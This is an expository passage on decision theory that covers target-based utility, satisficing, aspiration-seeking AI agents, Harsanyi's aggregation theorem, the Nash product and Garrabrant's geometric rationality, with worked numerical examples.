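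An analyst can answer that inconsistent replies are a reason to think again, and that preferences formed by careful thought are no worse for being new. That is a good answer when further thought leads to a stable trade-off. But suppose people must choose between saving a forest for certain and a gamble that saves either both the forest and a village or nothing. Some may think hard and still find no probability of success at which the two options are equally good. If there is also a range of probabilities over which they prefer neither option, they violate completeness. A single utility function would then misrepresent their preferences, because it would rank options that they leave unranked. A later section considers how they might choose.

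## Utility as the probability of reaching a target

People often find it easier to name a target than to state a utility. A firm wants to meet its customers' requirements, and a saver wants enough money to retire on. An agent that cares only about reaching a known target maximises expected utility by choosing the option most likely to reach it. Usually, though, the agent is unsure how much will be enough. Choosing the option most likely to reach an uncertain target can also be expected utility maximisation, and almost any utility function can be interpreted as the probability that an outcome reaches such a target.

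### One uncertain target

Let X be the amount of money an option yields and T the amount the agent needs. Both are uncertain, and we assume that they are independent. If the option yields x, the agent succeeds when T is no more than x, which has probability P(T ≤ x). The overall chance of success is the average over everything the option might yield:

P(X ≥ T) = p(x₁) × P(T ≤ x₁) + … + p(xₙ) × P(T ≤ xₙ).

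If we define U(x) as P(T ≤ x), the right-hand side is the option's expected utility. This step requires independence because the chance that x is enough must not depend on which option produced x.

The converse also holds. We can rescale any bounded utility function that rises with money to run from 0 at the worst amount to 1 at the best. If the function also meets a technical condition on jumps, it is then the cumulative distribution of some random quantity T. If T is independent of the options, an option's expected utility is the probability that it reaches T. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, proved this for lotteries with known probabilities. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended it to Leonard Savage's theory, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

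*Teaching Decision Theory in Applied Statistics Courses* (Bordley, 2001) gives the example of a person who has 200,000 dollars and wants a million dollars in ten years. The person could spend all of the 200,000 dollars on drilling for oil, which has a 5% chance of a find worth 5 million dollars and otherwise yields nothing. Future earnings and expenses will affect how much the person needs from this one decision. The table shows the chance of success under three assumptions about that amount.

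| Amount needed from this decision | Keep the money | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 million | 0% | 5% |
| Anything from 0 to 5 million, all equally likely | 4% | 5% |
| Exponential, with an even chance that 2.5 million is enough | 5.4% | 3.75% |

In the last row, P(T ≤ x) = 1 − e^(−x/R), with R about 3.6 million. Even 5 million is then enough only 75% of the time, so drilling succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.75. (Bordley treats 5 million as always enough, which gives 5% and the same decision.)

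The person in the last row is risk averse. Low targets are more likely than high ones, so each extra dollar is less likely than the last to turn failure into success. Bordley calls this assumption about the target optimistic, because a modest payoff may be enough. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call such a target pessimistic, because they picture it as a rival lottery that tends to turn out badly. If the target is most likely to lie near the agent's present wealth, the agent is risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses. Tversky and his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman described this pattern in prospect theory.

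### What the equivalence shows

An agent that maximises expected utility and an agent that maximises its chance of reaching the matching target choose alike among all lotteries, so nobody could tell them apart by their choices, as LiCalzi (1998) points out in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*. The equivalence therefore doesn't show that people have targets in mind. It also gives no new reason to accept the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since both agents satisfy them.

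Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three things the target might be: what the agent would get by declining the gamble, a threshold the agent does not know exactly, or the prize that somebody in the agent's position could fairly expect. They find none of these completely convincing.

A real target makes a difference when the agent receives news about it. If the person in the last row of the table learns that they need exactly a million dollars, drilling becomes the better choice, although neither option has changed. If the same utility function had merely reflected a declining enjoyment of money, there would have been no target to learn about. Reading utility as a probability is therefore most useful when the target is something the agent can investigate, such as a customer's requirements.

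### When the target depends on the option

Bordley and LiCalzi show how the equivalence can fail with the example of an investor who is unsure about inflation. Suppose inflation will be 6% or 1% with equal probability, and the investor needs a return one percentage point above it, so the target is 7% or 2%. One portfolio returns 8% if inflation is high and 2% if it is low, so it always meets the target. Another returns 2% if inflation is high and 8% if it is low, so it meets the target only half the time. Both portfolios have an equal chance of returning 8% or 2%, so every utility function on returns ranks them equally. The investor can restore the equivalence by describing outcomes as returns after inflation, which makes the target a constant one percentage point.

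A target can also shift because the agent's expectations change. Bordley and LiCalzi observe that people with a promising prospect commonly raise their targets. This doesn't affect whether the outcome meets the target if the target moves only part of the way towards the outcome. For example, if the target was 100 and the outcome is 140, moving the target halfway raises it to 120, and the outcome still exceeds it.

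If the target depends on the option as a whole, an agent can prefer less money to more. Suppose it sets a target of 120 for an option that yields 100 for certain, and a target of 40 for an option that yields 50 for certain. It then prefers 50 to 100, because only the 50 meets its target. An agent that wants more money has good reason not to set its targets this way.

Targets that vary between decisions can explain some common violations of independence. LiCalzi accounts for Allais's example by letting the target depend on the context. Suppose 2,500 dollars always meets the target and 0 dollars never does. In Allais's first choice, an agent prefers 2,400 dollars for certain if the chance that 2,400 meets the target is above 33/34, or about 97%. In the second, it prefers the 33% chance of 2,500 if that chance is below 33/34. No fixed target gives both preferences, but both follow if the chance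 that 2,400 meets the target is 98% in the first choice and 90% in the second.

On this account the target is lower when the options are better, which is the opposite of the tendency Bordley and LiCalzi describe. Castagnoli and Li Calzi compare this pattern to the saying "hope for the best, prepare for the worst". Whether such an agent is rational depends on why its target changes. It is responding to information if better options are evidence that it will need less, but if its needs have not changed, it is judging the same amount of money by two different standards.

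### Several targets

An agent with several goals may have a target for each. Bordley and Kirkwood (2004), in *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets*, consider agents whose utility depends only on which targets they meet. With two targets, let k₁ be the utility of meeting only the first and k₂ the utility of meeting only the second, on a scale from 0 for neither to 1 for both. If P₁ and P₂ are the chances of meeting each target and P₁₂ is the chance of meeting both, expected utility is

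k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)P₁₂.

If the two targets are independent, an outcome's chance of meeting both is the product of its chances of meeting each, and its utility has the same form as Keeney's two-attribute formula. If k₁ and k₂ sum to 1, the last term vanishes and we get the additive form, whether or not the targets are independent.

Bordley and Kirkwood compare an agent that needs to reach every target to a machine that stops if any part fails, and an agent that needs to reach only one to a machine with backup parts. Many other combinations are possible. In an example from Bordley and LiCalzi, a house is worth buying if its price is reasonable, or if its location and facilities are both satisfactory. If these three conditions are independent and have probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the house is worth buying with probability 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.71.

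With more targets, the agent must assign a utility to every set of targets it might meet. Seventeen targets require 131,070 utilities, besides the 0 for meeting none and the 1 for meeting all. *Non-additive multi-attribute fuzzy target-oriented decision analysis* (Yan, Huynh and colleagues, 2013) reduces this number with a rule for combining sets. If two non-overlapping sets of targets have utilities a and b, meeting both sets has utility a + b + kab. If the targets are also independent, this rule gives the multiplicative form, in which the single constant k again describes every interaction.

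Dependence between targets matters whenever the goals interact. Suppose a firm must beat a rival's new product on price and quality, and has a 50% chance on each. The chance of beating it on both could be as high as 0.5 if a rival that is strong on one tends to be strong on the other. It is 0.25 if the two targets are independent, and could be 0 if a rival that is strong on one is always weak on the other. With k₁ = k₂ = 0.3, expected utility in these three cases is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. With k₁ = k₂ = 0.7, it is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Positive dependence therefore helps a firm whose goals complement each other and harms one whose goals partly replace each other. Tsetlin and Winkler (2007), in *Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets*, study the effects of dependence between targets and of dependence in performance. Dependence in performance is what distinguishes Plan 3 (both goals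 or neither) from Plan 4 (A only or B only).

The same idea gives the three fuzzy rules for "and" a meaning in terms of probability. Suppose an agent needs to meet both targets, and an outcome has a 0.6 chance of meeting one and a 0.7 chance of meeting the other. The chance of meeting both is 0.6 if the targets rise and fall together as closely as possible, 0.42 if they are independent, and 0.3 if they are as opposed as possible. These are the scores under the minimum, product and Łukasiewicz rules, respectively. Each rule is therefore a proper utility function for an agent that believes its targets are related in the corresponding way. *Multi-attribute target-based utilities and extensions of fuzzy measures* (Fantozzi and Spizzichino, 2014) treats this kind of dependence in general.

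### What separate targets cannot represent

*On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* (Tsetlin and Winkler, 2006) shows that some utility functions over several attributes cannot be expressed as having a separate target for each attribute. One reason is that the factor 1 − k₁ − k₂ in the formula for two targets is the same at all levels of the attributes, so two goals cannot be complements at some levels and substitutes at others.

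The patient considering surgery in the previous section could have such preferences. If the patient's value function is V = x × y² and utility is 1 − e^(−V), better health increases the utility of extra consumption when V is below 1 and reduces it when V is above 1.

A single target for the outcome as a whole avoids the problem. The agent with desirabilities 10, 6, 3 and 0 might have a target that is "both goals" with probability 0.4, "A only" with probability 0.3 and "B only" with probability 0.3. An outcome succeeds if the agent likes it at least as much as the target. Plan 3 then succeeds with probability 0.5 and Plan 4 with probability 0.45, a tenth of their values of 5 and 4.5. But the agent must already have ranked the outcomes to use such a target, so the target doesn't help it make trade-offs between goals.

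An agent also loses information if it treats separate targets as known when they are not. Yan and colleagues describe a company that compared its new circuit tester, the OR 9000, with two rivals, the J941 and the Sentry 50, on 17 attributes. Keeney and Lilien had scored the testers with a weighted sum of values and put the Sentry 50 first at 0.154, the OR 9000 second at 0.133 and the J941 last at −0.180. Bordley and Kirkwood instead set each target at the better of the two rivals' levels and added up the weights of the targets met. This put the OR 9000 last, at 0.514 against 0.584 for the J941 and 0.820 for the Sentry 50. The OR 9000's price of 1.4 missed the target of 1, so it scored the same as the Sentry 50's price of 2.8. The OR 9000 also got no extra credit for delivery in half the time its rivals needed. Treating the targets as uncertain would have given partial credit for near misses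 and extra credit for exceeding the likely requirement.

### Stopping at good enough

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon described a different way to use targets, called satisficing. As Bordley and LiCalzi explain it, the agent sets a target and takes the first option that meets it, because comparing every option would take a lot of effort or be impossible.

When outcomes are certain and some option meets the target, a satisficer's choices maximise a utility function that assigns 1 to every satisfactory outcome and 0 to the rest. The function doesn't predict which satisfactory option the agent will pick, since that depends on the order in which the agent finds them.

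Under uncertainty this no longer works. Suppose the agent accepts the first option with at least a 90% chance of success. It will take a 90% or 95% chance, whichever it finds first, but it will pass over an 89% chance to get a 90% one. Expected utility can rank 90% and 95% equally only if success and failure have the same utility, and then 89% would rank equally too. The agent's standard therefore violates independence, and no utility function on success and failure can represent it.

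An expected utility maximiser can behave like a satisficer if outcomes include the cost of the search. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013) counts computation time and money among the attributes of a solution. Suppose each option's utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and examining another option lowers utility by 0.02. If the best option so far is worth r, examining one more improves on it by (1 − r)²/2 on average. This equals 0.02 when r = 0.8, so the maximiser will stop at the first option worth at least 0.8. This threshold depends on the cost of searching and on what the maximiser expects to find.

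An agent can also have a utility function without maximising it. In *Subjective expected utility without preferences*, Bouyssou and Marchant start from judgements that each option is either attractive or unattractive, and give conditions under which these judgements determine probabilities and utilities. The attractive options are then those whose expected utility is above some threshold. An agent who takes the first attractive option they find weighs goals and risks as a maximiser would, but may stop before finding the best option.

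### Aiming for a set level

A satisficer who wants at least a certain amount has no objection to getting as much as possible. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximise, studies agents with a stricter goal. These agents try to make the expected value of some total equal a set level, called an aspiration.

In one of the project's examples, an agent goes out to buy apples. It can walk to the market, which always gets it there in time, or take public transport, which does so with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose its aspiration is 4 apples. It could walk, then buy two packs with probability 1/3 and one pack otherwise, for an expected 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 3 = 4 apples. Or it could take public transport and buy two packs if it arrives in time, for an expected 2/3 × 6 = 4 apples.

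If the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly, it can meet an aspiration if and only if the level lies between the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve, here 0 and 6. It can meet any level in this range by randomising between the plan with the lowest expected total and the plan with the highest. The researchers warn that this would be a terrible way to act. An agent told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level might randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm instead randomises at each step between two less extreme actions, one expected to give too little and one too much, and then adjusts the aspiration for the next step.

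No utility function over outcomes can represent this goal. The agent rejects 3 apples for certain and 5 apples for certain, but accepts a fair coin toss between them because the average is 4. The independence axiom implies that a mixture cannot be better than both of its parts. An agent with two goals and an aspiration of 0.5 for the expected fulfilment of each would likewise accept Plan 4, which is a mixture of Plans 1 and 2, but reject Plans 1 and 2 themselves. It would also accept Plan 3, since an agent that averages first cannot distinguish Plan 3 from Plan 4.

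An agent whose utility peaks at 4 apples behaves differently. If its utility is minus the squared distance from 4, then 3 apples have utility −1 and 6 apples have utility −4, so the agent walks to the market and always buys one pack.

The SatisfIA researchers reject maximisation because they doubt that any objective function could make a powerful AI system behave morally. A utility function with a peak would not satisfy them, because an agent that maximised it would still go to great lengths to raise its chance of reaching the peak from 99.8% to 99.9%. An agent can usually meet an aspiration in many ways, so it can choose a plan whose results vary little or one that has little effect on its surroundings. This choice matters because, as in the temperature example, a plan can meet the aspiration exactly on average and still be disastrous in every outcome.

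## Weighted sums and bargaining between goals

An agent with several goals is in some ways like a group of people who have to make one decision together. Economists have studied how a group should combine its members' preferences, and we can apply their results by treating each goal as a person with a utility function. The best-known result, by John Harsanyi, leads to a weighted sum of the goals' utilities. Bargaining theory leads to a product instead, and an agent that uses the product violates independence.

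### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a rule for evaluating prospects for a whole society. Applied to goals, the theorem has three premises:

- For each goal, the ranking of lotteries by how well they serve that goal alone satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The agent's overall ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
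- The overall ranking respects unanimity. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every goal, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for some goal, it is better overall.

It follows that the agent maximises the expected value of a weighted sum,

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions for the separate goals and all the weights are positive. (Harsanyi's original unanimity condition covered only lotteries that are equally good for everyone, which allows zero and negative weights.)

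*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a short proof for two people who like different fruit. The proof also works for two goals, A and B. Let (a, b) be an outcome that fulfils A to degree a and B to degree b. As in Haddawy and Hanks's scheme, each degree is also the outcome's utility for that goal alone. We set the overall utility of (1, 1) at 1 and that of (0, 0) at 0, and write w for the overall utility of (1, 0) and v for that of (0, 1).

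1. Compare (a, 0) with a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. The two are equally good for A, and B fails either way, so by unanimity they are equally good overall. The utility of (a, 0) is therefore aw.
2. By the same reasoning, the utility of (0, b) is bv.
3. Now compare a coin toss between (a, b) and (0, 0) with a coin toss between (a, 0) and (0, b). Each goal has the same prospects in both, so by unanimity the two are equally good. If x is the utility of (a, b), the first has expected utility x/2 and the second has (aw + bv)/2. Therefore x = aw + bv.

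The proof assumes that the goals can be fulfilled in every combination of degrees. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on this assumption in 1955 but made it explicit only in 1992. Without it, a weighted sum still follows from a harder proof, but the weights may not be unique. For example, if every possible outcome fulfilled either both goals or neither, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would rank lotteries the same way as weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

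### Unanimity among goals

When a and b are both 1, the coin tosses in step 3 are Plan 3 (both goals or neither) and Plan 4 (A only or B only). Unanimity requires the agent to be indifferent between them because each goal has a one-half chance of success under either plan. Unanimity therefore has the same effect as additive independence, the condition from which Fishburn derived a weighted sum. The agent with desirabilities 10, 6, 3 and 0 satisfies all four axioms but violates unanimity, because it values Plan 3 at 5 and Plan 4 at 4.5.

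For a society, unanimity has a strong justification. If two prospects are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, and there is nobody else, it is hard to see for whom one could be better. Harsanyi wanted to exclude the interests of a "superindividual state", but an agent with several goals is distinct from those goals and may care how they combine. Someone who wants a flight and a hotel room has good reason to prefer an even chance of both to the certainty of exactly one. For a single agent, unanimity is therefore reasonable only if the goals don't interact.

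The agent can satisfy the unanimity condition by listing "A and B" as a third goal. Plan 3 is better than Plan 4 for this goal, so the plans no longer tie on every goal, and the agent can use the weights 6, 3 and 1 as before.

When goals interact only slightly, a weighted sum is still a good approximation. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a weighted sum nearly represents any ranking that nearly respects unanimity. For the agent with desirabilities 10, 6, 3 and 0, the closest weighted sum (plus a constant) gives 9.75, 6.25, 3.25 and −0.25, and is never off by more than 0.25. It gives Plans 3 and 4 the same value, 4.75. If only the combination of A and B had any value, with desirabilities 10, 0, 0 and 0, the error would be ten times as large.

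### What determines the weights

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't specify their values. These depend on the units of the utility functions, which are arbitrary. If we measure u₁ from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, we divide its weight by 100 and every choice stays the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Harsanyi that the theorem neither assumes nor provides a way to compare one person's gains with another's.

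One way to set the weights is relative utilitarianism, which *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) applies to groups. It rescales each person's utility function so that the distance between the best and worst outcomes is the same for everyone, then adds the functions. This treats people equally, but there is no similar reason to treat goals equally. A patient who wants to survive an operation and also wants a decent breakfast would have to give both goals the same weight.

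A single agent's own preferences between lotteries are a better source for its weights. The weights w and v in the proof are the ones that analysts measure with lotteries in multi-attribute utility theory. The theorem gives the form of the agent's utility function, but the agent still has to make the trade-offs itself.

A weighted sum can also favour balance between goals, because the utility for a goal need not be proportional to the amount achieved. Suppose a musician has ten hours to practise the piano and the violin, and the utility for each is the square root of the hours spent on it. With equal weights, five hours on each gives √5 + √5, or about 4.5, while ten hours on one gives √10, or about 3.2. The economist Amartya Sen used this point about proportionality to argue that Harsanyi's theorem does not by itself support utilitarianism.

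But the same curve also describes the musician's attitude to risk. Five certain hours of piano have utility 2.2, while a coin toss between ten hours and none has expected utility 1.6. Someone who satisfies Harsanyi's premises cannot value balance between the goals and also be neutral about risk within each.

### An argument from wasted opportunities

*A fungibility theorem* derives a weighted sum without assuming that the agent's overall preferences satisfy the axioms. It addresses people who care about many things, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation, but have never settled how to trade them off. We can describe everything such a person will do as one policy, which specifies an action for every situation that might arise. If the policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy dominates it, then it maximises some weighted sum with non-negative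 weights.

The proof is geometric. A person can toss a coin to choose between two policies, so the combinations of expected values they can achieve form a region without dents. Through any point on the region's outer edge, we can draw a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two values) that touches the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

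Someone whose policy does not maximise any weighted sum of their values could get more of one value without giving up any of the others. Suppose a person gives up three units of A for one unit of B in the morning, and three units of B for one unit of A in the afternoon. They have then lost two units of each. A person with fixed positive weights would never make both trades.

This is a good argument for consistent exchange rates, but it assumes that the agent cares only about the expected amount of each value. An agent whose goals complement each other may reasonably choose a dominated option, such as the version of Plan 3 with a biased coin. Such an agent has to add the combinations it cares about to its list of values before it looks for weights.

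### Parts with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show what happens when people assign different ones. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour of the cake, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

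If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each expect 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

No fixed weights produce it. If the robot gives Alice's utility a weight of r and Bob's a weight of 1 − r, then giving Alice the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The robot will always favour Bob if r is below 1/3, always favour Alice if r is above 2/3, and always split the cake in between. The colour makes no difference. (Ties at exactly 1/3 and 2/3 don't help, because one person then expects at most 20.)

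Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed, so the weights shift as evidence comes in. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, while splitting it scores 20. In effect, the robot settles a bet between them. If they share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed and the policy follows Harsanyi's formula.

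It is doubtful that a group should want such a policy, since Alice and Bob agree on it only because each thinks the other is wrong. If the probability of red is p, Alice's expected utility is 30p and Bob's is 30(1 − p), so at least one of these is below 20 for any p. Economists call this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* avoids it by requiring the group to respect unanimity only where the members' beliefs agree.

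*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts proofs by Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and Mongin in the 1990s about groups whose members hold different beliefs. If such a group always follows its members' unanimous preferences and maximises expected utility by a single set of probabilities, one member becomes a dictator. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers members who may each hold a range of probabilities. It shows that, under two unanimity conditions, the group can take everyone's preferences into account only if all members share one precise set of probabilities.

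An ordinary agent with several goals avoids this difficulty because it applies one set of beliefs to every goal. Committees and firms do face it, as do theories that divide a mind into parts that make their own predictions.

### Alice, Bob and the linear cake

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a different objection to weighted sums, also with a cake. This time Alice and Bob agree on the facts, and each one's utility is proportional to the amount of cake he or she gets. They want to merge into a single agent that maximises a weighted sum. If Alice gets a share x of the cake and her weight is w, the sum is

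wx + (1 − w)(1 − x).

Alice gets all the cake if w is above one-half, and Bob gets it all if w is below one-half. If w is exactly one-half, every division scores the same, so the slightest outside incentive could lead the merged agent to give all the cake to one of them. Ngo concludes that a weighted sum cannot represent a preference for fairness between the two.

Tossing a coin for the cake would be fair, but independence does not allow the merged agent to prefer the toss to both of its outcomes. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists Diamond (1967) and Epstein and Segal (1992) among the critics who raised such questions of equity about Harsanyi's theorem, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite the same two works as denying independence.

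Ngo's readers made two main replies. One was that Alice and Bob would both reject any merger that left them off the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal options, and every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum. The other was that the cake example looks bad for weighted sums only because its frontier is a straight line, so equal weights cannot single out the middle. If utility has diminishing returns, the frontier is curved and equal weights can pick the middle. With Critch and Russell's utilities, they choose the even split, by 40 to 30. When the frontier is straight, Alice and Bob can toss a coin before merging and build an agent that favours the winner.

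The other reply was that people whose utility is proportional to cake should not mind the gamble. Suppose two people share a budget that can buy two cakes for whoever is cheaper to supply, or one cake for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Splitting the budget evenly gives each person 0.75 cakes on average, while spending it all on whoever is cheaper to supply gives each an average of 1. If this sounds unfair, that may be because most people's utility is not proportional to cake.

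Ngo accepted these points for idealised agents but answered that the arrangement fails in practice, because each party has a reason to misstate its costs and whoever ends up with no cake has a reason to break the deal. These problems are serious for two people or two firms, but they matter less for the goals of one agent, because the agent usually knows what it wants and doesn't have to rely on anyone's report.

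An agent can value fairness and keep all four axioms if it gives up unanimity. For example, it could score each division of the cake by x(1 − x), where x is one person's share. An even split then scores 0.25, and a division that gives one person everything scores 0. A coin toss for the whole cake also scores 0, although it gives each person the same expected amount as the even split. To value even chances as well as even outcomes, the agent has to either give up independence or count the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome.

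### The Nash product

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that does single out the middle of a straight frontier. It starts from the disagreement point, the utilities d₁ and d₂ that the parties would get if they failed to agree. Setting aside any option that leaves someone below that point, the parties choose the option that maximises the product of their expected gains:

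(E[u₁] − d₁) × (E[u₂] − d₂).

If Alice and Bob would get no cake without an agreement, the product is x(1 − x), where x is now Alice's expected share. It is highest when each expects half. A fair coin toss for the whole cake gives the same product as cutting it in half, because each person's share is averaged over the two outcomes before the shares are multiplied.

The units of utility no longer matter, because doubling u₁ and d₁ doubles the product for every option and leaves the ranking unchanged. The choice does depend on the disagreement point. Suppose an agent uses bargaining between its goals to choose the probability p of carrying out Plan 1 (A only) rather than Plan 2 (B only). If failure to agree would leave both goals unfulfilled, p is 0.5. If A would have a 20% chance even without a deal, the product is (p − 0.2)(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.6. Two people can often say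 what they would do if negotiations failed, but it is less clear what the disagreement point should be for the goals of a single agent.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has built a wider theory called geometric rationality on this product. Each goal has a utility function from 0 to 1 and a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The agent raises the expected utility for each goal to the power of the goal's weight and multiplies the results, which gives a weighted geometric mean. Harsanyi's rule with the same weights gives the weighted arithmetic mean. With equal weights, the four plans score as follows.

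| Plan | Chance of A | Chance of B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: A only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plan 2: B only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Plan 3: both or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plan 4: A only or B only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As with the product of expected fulfilments in the first section, Plan 4 beats both of the plans it mixes, which violates independence. The other three axioms hold because the rule assigns every lottery a number and that number varies continuously with the probabilities.

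A gambler who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, a strategy known as Kelly betting, also maximises the geometric mean of wealth. But the gambler still maximises expected utility, because the logarithm is taken of each outcome before averaging.

The geometric mean is attractive because it gives every goal a share. If A has a weight of 0.7 and B has 0.3, an agent choosing between Plans 1 and 2 by weighted sum always picks Plan 1. An agent using the geometric mean does best by giving A a 70% chance and B a 30% chance, in proportion to their weights.

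The rule gives a score of 0 to any plan that abandons a goal completely. Plan 1 is certain to fulfil A, but it scores the same as a plan that is certain to fulfil neither goal. This tie violates the strict part of unanimity, since Plan 1 is better for A and no worse for B. Plan 1 also scores lower than a plan with only a 1% chance of fulfilling each goal, which scores 0.01. Few agents with two separate goals would accept these results. They could soften the rule by giving failure a utility above 0, but their choice of that number would again affect how they trade one goal off against the other.

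### Bargaining once or many times

The theorem about policies implies that the option with the highest Nash product in a given set also maximises some weighted sum. Readers of *A fungibility theorem* pointed out that the weights vary from one set of options to another. Suppose an agent can divide its chances between a sure success on A and a sure success on B. It maximises the product by giving each a probability of 0.5, which also maximises a sum with equal weights. Now suppose that attempts at B succeed only half the time. The agent still maximises the product by dividing its chances equally, so A has a probability of 0.5 and B has 0.25. This maximises a weighted sum only if B has twice the weight of A. An agent can therefore choose a Pareto-optimal option every time without maximising the same weighted sum each time.

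This flexibility can be wasteful. If the agent is equally likely to face either problem and bargains afresh each time, A has an overall chance of 0.5 and B has an overall chance of 0.375. If it instead pursued B whenever B is easy and A whenever B is hard, each goal would have an overall chance of 0.5, which raises B's chance without lowering A's.

The agent can get this result from the Nash product if it bargains only once, before it knows which of the two problems it will face, and chooses a policy that covers both. It must then follow that policy even in a situation where one goal gets nothing.

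### After the coin lands

The same issue arises when an agent chooses Plan 4. Suppose the coin selects A. Fulfilling A for certain and leaving B unfulfilled scores 0, while tossing again scores 0.5, so the agent wants to toss again. This happens after every toss. If each toss uses a little of the agent's resources, the agent keeps spending them and never acts.

An expected utility maximiser never has this problem. It is willing to toss the coin only if it values both results equally, because otherwise it would prefer the better result to the toss and choose that result directly.

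Garrabrant replies that the agent should keep to the policy it chose at the start. From that point of view, B has already had its chance, and a second toss gains nothing because each goal's overall chance stays at 0.5 and the agent has to pay for the toss. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it keeps following the policy that was best before it received its latest information.

Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job offer that would take them to California, which he would like much better than either city. The numbers below are one set that fits this example.

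| City | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

If California were not a possibility, they would choose Boston, where the product of their utilities is 8, over Atlanta, where it is 6. But suppose there is an 80% chance that they will move to California. If they would otherwise move to Atlanta, Alice's expected utility is 2.2 and Bob's is 8.4, with a product of about 18.5. If they would otherwise move to Boston, the figures are 2 and 8.8, with a product of 17.6. So they plan to move to Atlanta, which Alice prefers, if the California offer doesn't come, because Bob already benefits greatly from the likely move to California.

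This violates independence, since adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reverses the choice. If the offer doesn't come and the couple choose afresh, they will prefer Boston and might pay to change their plans. If they keep to their policy instead, they will go to Atlanta and refuse to switch. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that dropping independence need not make an agent irrational or exploitable, and connects this to updateless decision theory.

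The reply protects the agent from paying for endless tosses, but it makes what the agent should do depend on what might have happened and didn't. Two couples with the same tastes and the same two cities to choose from may have to move to different places because one couple once had a chance of moving to California. Garrabrant goes further and suggests that a couple who never discussed losing the offer might still follow the plan they would have made if they had. It is then hard to say which moment counts as the start, and a different starting point can lead to a different choice.

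One of Garrabrant's readers proposed keeping independence by including the job offer in the description of the outcome. "Atlanta after losing the offer" and "Atlanta when there was never an offer" would then be different outcomes with different utilities. This fits the rule that outcomes should describe everything the agent cares about. If the couple care about having taken turns, a utility function can include that. But independence then rules out less, because almost any reversal can be explained by some difference in the history.

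Whether fairness justifies any of this depends on who the parties are. Bob and Alice are separate people, and each can complain of being ignored. It is less obvious that someone who wants to learn both Spanish and the cello treats either goal unfairly by choosing the other. Such a person can also take turns without violating any axiom. If the outcome is a whole year of evenings, and each additional evening of practice is worth less than the one before, maximising an ordinary utility function means spending some evenings on each.

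### Coalitional agency

Ngo hopes to turn ideas like these into a general theory in which every agent is a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. The theory is meant to apply equally to the parts of a mind, to people, to companies and to countries. An earlier essay, *Coalitional agency*, sets out three assumptions:

- Goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests.
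- The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and the others determines how they change.
- Outside incentives influence the bargaining but do not dominate it.

The essay raises objections to all three. The first is speculative even for AI systems as a whole, and more so for their parts. The second faces the problem that developers may retrain an AI system in ways that its goals cannot influence. The third involves binding agreements, but it is unclear what would bind a later self to a promise made by an earlier self who knew much less. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past commitments cannot expect its future selves to keep its present ones.

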